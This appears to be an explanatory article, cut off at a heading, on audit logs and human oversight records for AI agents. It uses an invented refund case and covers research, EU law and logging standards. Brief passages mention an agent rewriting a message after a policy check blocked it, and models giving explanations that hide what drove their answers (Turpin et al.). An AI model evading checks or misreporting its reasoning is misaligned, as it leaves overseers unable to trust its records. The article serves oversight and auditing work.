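# Audit Logs and Records of Human Oversight in AI Debugging and Stakeholder Trust

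## What audit logs and oversight records are

An audit log is a chronological record of what a computer system did and who authorised it. For an AI system, the log covers the instructions and data the system received, the outputs it produced and the actions that followed. An oversight record covers what the people in charge of the system saw, approved, changed or stopped. Engineers read these records to find faults, and companies show them to customers, auditors and regulators as evidence of how a system behaved.

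The records matter more now that AI systems act as well as write. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, calling tools such as a database search or a payment service and acting on the results. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from three questions people ask after an agent does harm: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They argue that for most agents in use today, nobody can answer these questions with confidence. Their evidence for "most" is indirect. It comes largely from a security scan of six open-source projects, run with their own tool, and they examined no commercial system.

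### An invented refund case

In a hypothetical example, a shop uses an AI agent for customer support and requires an employee to approve any refund above $100.

1. A customer returns one $40 item from a $340 order.
2. The agent looks up the order and receives both figures.
3. The agent proposes a refund of $340.
4. An employee approves the refund after four seconds, on a screen that shows only the customer's name and the amount.
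5. The shop pays the customer $340.

The shop has overpaid by $300. A correct proposal of $40 would have fallen below the threshold and gone out without any human check. The agent's mistake triggered the employee's review, and the employee approved the wrong amount. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, and the company that built or supplied the agent is the provider.

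### Four kinds of record

A *log* is any record a system produces as it runs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations, lists the user's messages, the model's replies, its written reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' results, and details such as times and error codes as parts of a log. The shop's log would hold the customer's message, the result of the order search, the proposal, the employee's click and the payment confirmation. These entries would probably be spread across several databases and mixed with entries from thousands of other customers.

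A *trace*, or transcript, lists the entries from one run in order. From the trace of the refund, an engineer can see that the $40 figure reached the agent before it proposed $340, but it is harder to see why the agent used the larger figure. Nian and colleagues note that a trace shows what each step did, but the reader has to infer what the step relied on. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for agent software, proposes that the software also store the reasons, by keeping the model's chain of reasoning and a link from each action to the request behind it.

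An *audit trail* is a chronological record that links what a system did to the people who authorised it and is tamper-evident, meaning that a later change leaves a detectable mark. This definition follows *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term more broadly in its glossary, as any chronological record that reconstructs a sequence of activities. *A Standard Audit Trail Format*, an older proposal from computer security, treats "logs" as the more proper name for audit trails.

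Their trail covers a model's training data, further training, release and monitoring. Nian and colleagues object that this leaves out the tool calls, retries and approval steps inside a single run. The objection is fair for the refund, where the shop needs to know which employee approved which payment. But the shop may also want to know who allowed the agent to handle refunds at all, and on what evidence. That approval took place months before the customer wrote in. An audit trail of the shop's agent should cover both approvals.

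An *oversight record* documents what a human supervisor saw, decided and did. The decision may be an approval, an edit, a stop or an *override*, which replaces or reverses what the AI system proposed or did. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls for recording human approvals, overrides and corrections alongside the agent's own decisions, partly for audit and partly to improve the agent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes recording who acted on the system's output, who could have overruled it (even if they did nothing), and the outcome.

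A system can have an approval step without keeping a meaningful oversight record. *Right to History* (2026) gives the example of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, whose function for pausing a run produces no verifiable history. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a stricter design. The agent does reversible look-ups alone, an analyst countersigns medium-impact actions, and actions that affect customers or are hard to reverse need a named person's explicit approval with a recorded justification. An employee who had to type a reason for the $340 refund would almost certainly have taken longer than four seconds to approve it.

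The four terms overlap. The employee's click is an entry in the log, a step in the trace, and part of both the oversight record and the audit trail. The four differ in what else they record with the click and in how far an outsider can rely on them.

### Model cards and dashboards

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and limits. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents curated and static because someone compiles them, often by hand from internal notes, to describe a model at release. A model card might state that the shop's model sometimes confuses amounts, but it could not include the refund, because the developer wrote the card before the customer sent anything back.

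Monitoring dashboards are up to date, but they show a system's condition only in outline, such as how many requests came in, how long the replies took and how many tool calls failed. The refund would look like a success on such a dashboard, since every tool worked and the payment went through. Nian and colleagues argue that these "observability" tools are not enough, because a dashboard may collect prompts and tool names and still omit the approvals, the identity of the caller and any guarantee that the data are intact. Their argument is about what dashboards usually leave out, and a company could still build one on top of a proper audit trail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks that recommend alerts and dashboards that draw on audit data, so that staff notice an incident in time.

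### Where the idea comes from

Audit trails come from bookkeeping and computer security. The glossary of ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, still lists an accounting sense of *audit trail* (the records of accounting operations that form the basis for an audit) alongside the security senses. For computers that hold classified material, *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* required enough detail to trace an event to the individual or process that took the action, or on whose behalf it was taken. NIST (1997) noted that administrators could consult an audit trail as part of regular operations, or an organisation could keep it as "a kind of insurance policy" and consult it only after a problem such as an outage.

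Aviation supplied a second model. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958. The early recorders logged both the pilots' control movements and the positions of the aircraft's surfaces, so investigators could compare what the crew did with what the aircraft did. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) recounts this history and puts the number of measurements on modern aircraft at more than 1,000. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) had proposed the same kind of device for robots and autonomous systems. It argued that the device would be critical for discovering why and how a robot caused an accident, and that such machines were unlikely to win public trust without it. Decades of accident investigation support the first claim, but the second is a prediction about how people will react, which experience with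 flight recorders alone cannot settle.

The 2022 paper turned the proposal into a draft standard. Data flow one way, from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect the robot. Winfield and colleagues meant the device for both debugging and accident inquiries, but the list of fields suits accident inquiries better. The name and contact details of a responsible person are compulsory, while the robot's reason for a decision is optional. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) then presented the black box as a general pattern for AI systems that also records the operator's behaviour, such as that of the driver in a car with automated driving.

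Lawmakers and standards bodies also took up record-keeping. Bengio and colleagues point to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* is the final draft of an international standard on how AI systems should log events.

In 2026, Ojewale and colleagues extended the record of technical events to include management decisions. Their trail has entries for approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a standard control for a limited time or purpose) and attestations (formal statements that, for example, an evaluation is complete). Each entry records who made the decision, the reason for it and its scope. Companies have tended to leave this information in emails and tickets, where an investigator may struggle to match it to the version of the system that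 was running.

### Diagnosis and proof

People who want to repair a system need detailed information quickly. When Dubois and colleagues tested models on a set of computer-security puzzles, the models did unexpectedly badly. The researchers couldn't tell why from the scores, but when they read the transcripts they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only a few of the refusals, because the models phrased them in so many ways. The researchers could read the transcripts only because they had kept more than the scores or the fields they expected to need.

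Outsiders have no particular reason to trust the company that kept the record. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outside stakeholders and the public do not see companies' internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. *Right to History* also distinguishes knowing what happened from proving it to third parties. Proof requires a complete, intact record that names a responsible person.

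Completeness is the least obvious of these requirements. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The record shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, that the agent rewrote the message, and that a human approved the second version. Without these events, an auditor cannot tell ordinary work from an attempt to get around the policy. They therefore allow for three results when an auditor checks a record against a rule: the system complied, the system violated the rule, or the record has too little information to decide. If the shop's log didn't include approvals, an auditor could not determine whether any given refund above $100 followed the shop's rule, however many other events the log contained.

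A good debugging log can easily fail as proof. If the shop keeps full transcripts in an ordinary database and the whole support team approves refunds through one shared login, an engineer could find the wrong figure within minutes, but a regulator could not tell whether someone had edited an entry or who had approved the refund. Limited storage can also mean that records are overwritten before anyone looks for them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that flight recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data before overwriting it, and that car recorders may keep as little as 30 seconds. That works for crashes, which are noticed at once, but a wrong refund may not be noticed until the shop closes its quarterly accounts.

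Records made for outsiders can, in turn, lack the detail engineers need. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy and limit volume, the audit trail may hold redacted summaries and hashes (short codes computed from the full text), with pointers to richer logs under tighter access. An auditor can use such a trail to confirm the order of events and the approver's name, but an engineer with only this trail might never see the $40. The pointers let one set of records serve both auditors and engineers, provided the fuller logs still exist when someone needs them.

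Ojewale and colleagues accept that even a complete and intact audit trail shows the order of events but not their cause. In their hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The trail records the model version, the settings and the approvals, but the bank still has to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why the customer got that advice.

The refund record could reassure an auditor. The rule required approval above $100, and an employee approved the refund before the money moved, so the auditor would correctly conclude that the shop complied. An auditor would find the $300 loss only by comparing the payment with the price of the returned item, and would see how weak the check was only if the oversight record included the four seconds and the contents of the screen. *Who Can Say No?* maintains that a company can defend every decision if it has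 a record of who acted, who could have overruled the system and what came of it. A full record of this refund would make the decision harder to defend. That is a good reason to keep one, but it might also make the shop reluctant to do so.

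## Choosing which events and details to record

A company chooses what its AI system will record before it knows what will go wrong. Nian and colleagues point out that if the software left a field out of every entry and the value survives nowhere else, no later analysis can restore it. The shop's order database may still hold the $40 price months after the refund, but it can't show whether the agent received that price, which depends on what the order search returned during the run.

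The shop can reduce this risk by first listing the questions that readers of the record are likely to ask. It then works out which fields each answer needs and records them at a point in the software where they are all available.

| Question | Fields needed | Recording point |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent propose $340? | Search result as the agent received it, instructions, model version, proposal | The scaffold (the software that passes instructions and tool results to the model) |
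| Did an employee approve the refund before the shop paid? | Refund number, employee's identity, decision, times of approval and payment | Approval screen and payment service |
| How much did the shop overpay? | Price of the returned item, amount paid | Order database and payment service |
| Who allowed the agent to handle refunds? | Approver, date, limits on use, test results | Release process |

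Developers can easily choose the wrong recording point. A log at the payment service would hold the amount and time of every refund, but not the $40, because the agent sends the service only the sum to pay. Entries about the same refund also need a shared refund number. Without one, an engineer has to match them by customer name and time, which is slow and sometimes wrong.

A good place to record tool calls is between the model's decision to use a tool and the tool's execution. Nian and colleagues describe their own program, Aegis, which works at this point. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and it records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were under about 23 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply, so the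 added delay is a poor reason to leave tool calls out of the record. These measurements don't cover storage costs or the risk to customers' privacy.

### Five properties of a usable record

Nian and colleagues check whether a list of fields is long enough by starting from the verdict an auditor has to reach. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a given rule, r is who was responsible, and σ is what guarantees that the record is intact. Each part of the verdict depends on a different property of the record.

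*Action recoverability*, an auditor's ability to reconstruct what the system did, has two measures. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields kept for each recorded action, averaged over those actions. Suppose the shop counts four relevant actions (search, proposal, approval and payment) and its log lacks the approval. Coverage is 3/4. If the log also keeps the search query but not the result, fidelity is 1/2 for the search and 1 for the proposal and the payment, an average of about 0.83. The missing approval doesn't lower fidelity, because the average includes only recorded actions, so a shop that reported fidelity alone would make its log look more complete than it is.

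*Lifecycle coverage* is how fully a log records the phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. One measure is the share of phases recorded. The other, gap burden, is the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time. Length is a poor guide to importance here. The employee's review lasted four seconds, so a log without it would have a tiny gap burden in time but lack the phase an auditor most needs.

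Nian and colleagues admit that missing entries also make these measures harder to interpret. A record with no approval entry may mean that nobody approved the refund, or that somebody did and the software failed to record it. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may help. If the shop's software wrote an entry whenever the approval screen opened, a missing decision would be easy to notice.

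*Policy checkability* is the share of rules for which an auditor can tell from the record whether the rule was followed. *Detection latency* is the time between a violation and when the record makes it detectable. Both measures apply only to rules that software can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". The present framework does not cover a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to interpret the text.

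*Responsibility attribution* requires the whole chain from the executor of an action back to whoever started it. Its measures are the share of actions with a complete chain and the average length of the chain that an auditor can recover. The count starts at the executor and stops at the first gap. For the refund, the chain might run from the payment service to the employee, then the agent, then the customer. If the employee's identity is missing, the recovered length is one out of four, even if the log names the agent and the customer.

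*Evidence integrity* covers how well a record is protected against undetected changes, from no protection to digital signatures, and how long the record takes to verify.

The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a score. A system counts as auditable if it passes a set of thresholds, but each organisation has to choose its own without guidance from Nian and colleagues. Calculating the coverage rate also requires a count of the actions that took place, which a log with gaps can't supply. The shop could get that count from staged refunds, in which testers know every step in advance. Nian and colleagues haven't yet measured all five properties on a single deployed system, and their argument that five are enough is informal.

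### How one missing field blocks a verdict

The most practical result in *Auditable Agents* is that a rule is undecidable (⊥) if any field an auditor needs to decide it is missing from the records of all the steps in the run that could supply that field. This follows because, by definition, an auditor can decide a rule only if the recorded fields together include every field needed.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it does follow almost directly from the definition. It is useful as a warning against relying on the volume of logs. If the shop's log has no approval field, the shop can't determine whether it kept its $100 rule, however much else it records.

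Under a conditional rule, different cases can need different fields. The shop requires approval only for refunds above $100, so the amount alone shows that a $40 refund complied. The shop should therefore work out the fields separately for refunds above and below the threshold. An auditor might also infer an approval from other evidence. If the payment service rejects any payment above $100 that lacks an approval code, a completed payment suggests that someone approved it. But this assumes that the block worked, which may be what the auditor wants to test.

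The fields a log needs depend on how the rule is worded. A yes-or-no approval field is enough for the rule "every refund above $100 has an approval", but the rule "an employee approves the refund before the shop pays" also requires the employee's identity and the times of the approval and the payment.

Listing the fields can also reveal a missing rule. Answering the question about overpayment requires the price of the returned item. Once the shop records that price next to the proposed refund, software can compare them. A rule that no refund may exceed the price of the returned goods would have stopped the $340 payment without relying on the employee.

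### Events outside the run

Some of the shop's questions concern decisions that people made long before the customer wrote in. Ojewale and colleagues list the events that a record of a model's whole life should include:

- *Data:* each dataset's version, origin, size and preparation, and any approval to use it.
- *Model version:* the base model and its licence terms, any further training with its code version and settings, and each saved version that results.
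- *Prompt and configuration changes:* new instructions, tools, data sources, safety filters or settings that control how varied the answers are.
- *Evaluation:* the results, the test data or scenarios, and the limits that people knew about when they signed off.
- *Release approval:* who authorised the release, for which users and on what conditions, followed by the release itself and any later expansion or rollback.
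- *Monitoring:* basic data on requests and replies, safety filters that fired, signs of drift (a gradual change in inputs or performance), and incidents from discovery to repair.

Suppose someone at the shop had rewritten the agent's instructions the day before the refund. A good trace would contain the new instructions, but an engineer looking at one run would have no reason to suspect they had changed. A log entry for the change would show who made it and when, so the engineer could check whether other refunds went wrong after that date.

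Ojewale and colleagues ask for enough configuration detail to show when a change in settings might explain a change in results, but not for every low-level setting. Because it is hard to judge in advance which settings will matter, a simpler approach is to save each complete configuration once, under a version number, and include the current version number in every log entry.

To show that such records are practical, Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library that attaches to common training and web-service software. The library shows that the recording is technically simple. They describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements, and they leave the study of how auditors and developers would use the records to future research.

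Their format has a compact core of shared fields and an open "details" field for whatever a particular system needs. An entry for step 3 of the refund case, with invented values, might look like this:

```
event_id:        evt-0003
timestamp:       2026-03-02T14:07:31Z
system:          customer-support
actor:           refund-agent
event_type:      RefundProposed
model_id:        support-model-7
dataset_id:      support-data-4
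deployment_id:   web-shop-12
details:
  refund_id:             R-5521
  config_version:        31
  input_event:           evt-0002   (order search)
  order_total:           340.00 USD
  returned_item_price:   40.00 USD
  proposed_refund:       340.00 USD
  approval_required:     yes
prev_hash:       9f2c...
curr_hash:       41ab...
```

The two hashes link the entry to the one before it, which makes later changes detectable. The event type "RefundProposed" was added to the original list. The "input_event" field points to the search result the agent received, providing the link between steps that Nian and colleagues find missing from ordinary traces.

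Ojewale and colleagues also suggest "profiles", which add requirements to the core for particular sectors. A profile might require an approval entry before any entry for a completed release. The shop could likewise require an approval entry before any payment above $100, and software could then search the log for payments that lack one.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act leaves most of the choice of events to the provider. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, the automatic logs of high-risk systems must serve three purposes. They help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They let the provider monitor the system once it is on the market. And they let the deployer monitor it in operation. (The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated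 in October 2026, expects the Act to take full effect in 2028.)

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The minimum record contains:

- the start and end time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
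- the identity of the people who verified the results.

With the records on this minimum list, a person whom the police stopped after a false match could find out which image caused it, which database the system searched and who checked the result. But the list includes the reviewers' names without their decisions, so the records wouldn't show whether a reviewer had doubts. The list also leaves out input that produced no match, so nobody can calculate how often the system missed someone in the database. Keeping that input would mean storing the face of everyone who walked past the camera, which is a good reason to leave it out.

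A shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, so Article 12 would not apply to it. The shop may still want to borrow from the technical standards that experts are writing to support the article.

### The draft standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), it provides the technical foundation for prEN 18229-1, a European standard that connects that foundation to the AI Act.

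ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, makes risk the main basis for choosing events. Developers must consider risk when they decide which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it should log. They must also explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. For an auditor, this may be the most valuable requirement in the draft, because developers have to justify leaving events out of the log.

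Ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight are the three kinds of trigger for a log entry. In ordinary operation, the trigger might be a user's request, its outcome or a software error. Automated monitoring might trigger an entry when it detects drift or an attack. An entry can include a time, a source, an event code, a severity level and the data itself.

In VDE's summary, the information a log must capture is mostly about errors: codes, messages, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. The refund involved no error in this sense because every tool worked, so a log that met only the error requirements would contain very little about it. The shop would depend on the entries for the request, its outcome and the employee's approval, and on the amounts it had chosen to include.

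CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of the European standard, defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's operation to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The shop needs a broader test, because an agent can meet both conditions and still refund the wrong amount.

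The draft also defines harm narrowly, as injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. It counts damage to property only if that can lead to one of these, so a $300 overpayment would not qualify. A company that used only this definition to choose which events to record could comply with the standard but be unable to explain its most common customer complaints.

The European draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, a definition that deserves wider use. Under it, software could log that an expected approval never arrived, which would help with the ambiguity that Nian and colleagues identified in records with missing phases.

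Neither standard was final in early June 2026, when Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone to national standards bodies for comment. On its project page *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards institute DIN lists ISO/IEC 24970 with a 2026 number but still lists its European version as a final draft. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, according to its catalogue.

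The logging draft's status matters because following a European standard can give a company a legal presumption that it meets the matching requirements, but only after the EU cites that standard in its Official Journal. The EU has cited a related standard on quality management, EN 18286, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the European Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. The logging draft refers to EN 18286, but the EU has not cited the draft itself. Until it does, a company can use the draft as guidance, though the text may change.

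### OpenTelemetry

Engineers have a less formal standard called OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and measurements so that monitoring tools from different companies can read the same data. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation's start, end and named attributes. Spans nest, so a trace can show that a customer's request started an agent, which called a model, which called a tool.

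The project's conventions for generative AI give these attributes standard names. For example, "gen_ai.request.model" holds the name of the model and "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" holds the amount of text it received. The conventions also cover tool calls and the start of an agent's work. A company that uses them doesn't have to invent its own names or rewrite them when it changes supplier.

The defaults suit performance monitoring better than auditing. In the 2025 versions, which the project still labelled as under development, recording the text of messages and the arguments and results of tool calls was optional, partly because they can contain personal data. A default trace of the refund would show which model ran, which tools it called and how long each call took, but not the $40 or the $340. The shop would have to turn on content recording and add its own attributes for the approval.

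Nian and colleagues find similar gaps in *AgentOps*, a 2024 study that surveyed 17 monitoring tools and proposed its own set of spans for agents. They give it partial credit for recording actions, phases and checkable rules, but no credit for responsibility or integrity. *AgentOps* warns that it may have missed links between steps.

### Full or selective capture

When it is unclear which events will matter, the simplest approach is to record everything. The best argument for this is in ISO/IEC's draft, which says that developers and others "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running" and that what is important can change later. The UK AI Security Institute's guide to log analysis supports this, since the institute's researchers found the agents' unexpected refusals only because they had kept whole transcripts.

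Recording everything has drawbacks, however. According to the same ISO/IEC draft, logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. Ojewale and colleagues expect long-running systems to produce millions of records. Recording everything can also compromise privacy, since a full transcript of a customer-support conversation may include an address, a health complaint or a card number that the customer typed by mistake.

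Nian and colleagues recommend selective recording, with fields chosen to fit the organisation's rules. This is in tension with their own proposition, because a record that fits today's rules may lack a field that next year's rules need. Selective recording is safest where the questions stay the same, such as who approved a payment, and riskier for debugging, where engineers often don't know the question until something has gone wrong.

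How the shop chooses which traces to keep also matters. If it kept full traces of a random 1% of runs, it would have a 99% chance of losing the one it needed. Random samples are good for estimating how often a fault occurs but bad for explaining a particular complaint. If the shop kept full traces only after errors, it would certainly lose the trace of the refund, because no error occurred. A rule to keep every run with a refund above $100 would have kept that trace, but would miss a customer who received $90 instead of $9.

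A mixed approach seems best for the shop. It should record the inputs, amounts, approvals and version numbers for every refund, since these fields are small and are enough to answer most of the questions in the table. It should also keep full transcripts of every run during the first months and after each major change, when unknown faults are most likely, then keep less once it knows which details its staff use. The European draft also provides for continually reassessing which events to log. The shop should never record only a sample of approvals, because an auditor may ask about any of them.

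### The model's own explanation

Having the agent explain each action in a sentence could save space, but the explanation may be wrong about the cause. The shop's agent could write, "Refunded the full order because the customer returned it." This is easy to read, and an engineer would see at once that the agent had confused one item with the whole order. But the explanation is another output of the model, and nothing guarantees that it describes the process that produced the $340 refund.

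Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Ojewale and colleagues cite. In one experiment, they gave models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may give more accurate explanations. But the researchers could detect the false explanations only because they knew exactly what input the models had received.

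Inputs and actions are stronger evidence than the agent's own account because other software records them. The order system returned $40 and $340, and the payment service paid $340, whatever the agent wrote. Within a log entry, the "input_event" field is likewise evidence of what the agent received if the scaffold fills it in from the actual search, but only the model's claim if the model fills it in.

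The explanation is still worth keeping, labeled as the model's own. It can give an engineer a first idea to test, and a mismatch between it and the recorded inputs is a useful sign of a fault. For example, if the agent wrote that the search had returned only one price, the engineer could open the search result and find two.

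## Recording what human overseers saw and did

The shop's software can record an employee's approval as easily as an agent's tool call, but the entry may show only that someone pressed a button.

### Kinds of oversight action

Supervisors can act in at least seven ways. The record of each action should include the person's identity and role, what the screen showed, how long the decision took, the reason for it and what happened next. Of these, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires only the identity, and only for remote biometric identification. The role matters because a name doesn't show whether the person had authority to approve a refund of a given size. The record should also include details specific to the type of action.

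| Action | Example | Further details |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An employee accepts the $340 refund | Exact payee and amount, and whether the approval covers one refund or several |
| Rejection | An employee refuses it | Whether the agent proposed it again |
| Edit | An employee changes $340 to $40 | Both amounts |
| Override | A manager reverses a refund the agent has already issued | The agent's action, the replacement, and whether it took effect |
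| Escalation | An employee passes the refund to a manager | The manager's name, waiting time and decision |
| Stop | An employee halts the agent partway through | Last completed step and any payments already made |
| Decision not to act | An employee watches the agent and lets it continue | What the employee could have stopped, and until when |

A log should state exactly what each approval covered. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that some coding tools distinguish approval of one action from permission for a whole session. If a log labels both "approved", an auditor may mistake a single click for 50 separate reviews. The software can also carry out a different action from the one approved, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes, so the log should record both.

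Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that an agent can use one approval several times when it retries a task or resumes after a crash. The customer could then receive $340 twice, even though a person approved the payment only once. They propose that the software count how often it has used each approval.

Medical software shows why the reason and the outcome belong in the record. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,243 alerts that urged primary-care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and had to pick a reason from a list. The most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, which is sensible before prescribing a drug. Doctors put off another 14.6% of the alerts until the next visit. They didn't have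 to give a reason for doing so, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they were busy or had found an easy way to dismiss the alert.

When a doctor accepted an alert, the software placed the recommended orders in a basket, and doctors later signed only about a third of them. A log that ended at "accepted" would have greatly overstated how many patients got the treatment. It would also have missed doctors who closed the alert and ordered the same drug elsewhere in the system.

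The contents of the screen matter because people can review only what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classified 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a one-line command like this.

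The shop can save each version of the approval screen once, then record the version number and the values displayed for each approval, instead of taking a screenshot every time.

### The oversight record for step 4

With invented values, the full record of the employee's approval might look like this:

```
REVIEW
event_id:          evt-0004
refund_id:         R-5521
proposal:          evt-0003
action:            approval
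reviewer:          employee-118
role:              support staff, may approve up to 500 USD
screen_version:    refund-approval-6
screen_showed:     customer name; refund of 340.00 USD
details_opened:    none
screen_opened:     2026-03-02T14:07:48Z
decided:           2026-03-02T14:07:52Z   (4 seconds)
reason:            none given
approved_action:   pay 340.00 USD to customer C-2087, once
prev_hash:         41ab...
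curr_hash:         c07e...
```

OUTCOME
event_id:          evt-0005
approval:          evt-0004
executed_action:   paid 340.00 USD to customer C-2087
executed_at:       2026-03-02T14:07:54Z
times_executed:    1
prev_hash:         c07e...
curr_hash:         5d90...
```

The software fills in every field except the reason. The payment has its own entry because it happens after the approval, and the shop shouldn't change an earlier entry.

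An auditor can confirm from this record that the employee had authority to approve the refund and that the shop paid the approved amount once. The auditor can also see that the screen omitted the price of the returned item and that the employee didn't open the order. The screen's design is at least as much to blame as the employee, but nobody could tell that from an entry that read only "approved by employee-118".

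### Approvals missing from existing logs

Shah and Kathrotia write that existing agent logs rarely include approvals and never include timestamps, citing *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026). Kekatos and colleagues examined three public collections of recorded runs that researchers use to test agents' safety and security. They found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 runs in AgentDojo, 6 of 483 in STAC and 2 of 571 in R-Judge. All three collections recorded the order of events but not the actual times.

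These are test collections, so the numbers don't show what companies record in live systems. The design of the tests also explains much of the gap. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything. STAC allows several messages from the user. When the researchers searched those messages for words that grant permission, the count rose from 6 to 39, but the permission came before the harmful step in only 3 runs.

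For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing anything. In 52.5% of the runs, the customer gave permission before such a change. Agent logs can therefore contain approvals if the software stops to ask for them. But these approvals come from the customer, so the logs wouldn't show whether an employee had approved a refund.

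The missing approvals make automatic checks much less useful. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules such as "a payment requires an earlier approval" on the AgentDojo runs. With no approvals recorded, the checker flagged every risky type of action, and so flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. They propose recording at least twelve fields per event, including the time, the person or program that acted, the recipient and an approval number. They also want each approval tied to the exact payee and amount, as in the record above.

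### Why an approval does not prove review

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the search for faults as a signal detection task. The supervisor must have access to the relevant information, notice it and then interpret it correctly. The approval of the $340 refund failed at the first stage because the screen didn't show the $40 price. If it had, the employee might still have overlooked the price, or seen it and assumed that the customer had returned the whole order. The employee's click would look the same whether the price was missing, overlooked or misinterpreted.

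People also tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If the shop requires a typed entry in the "reason" field for rejections but not for approvals, it likewise makes approval the easier choice.

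In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a fault but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A box on the approval screen for "I am confident this is correct" would therefore add little to the record.

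A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The second group included only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

People who don't write software also approve many agent actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of these extra actions. Some of those approvals were probably deliberate, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The approvals from 12 of the 34 to read private messages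 are harder to explain.

The problem remained when people saw fewer prompts. Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They mostly chose "ask", and approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about.

### Approval habits among users of coding agents

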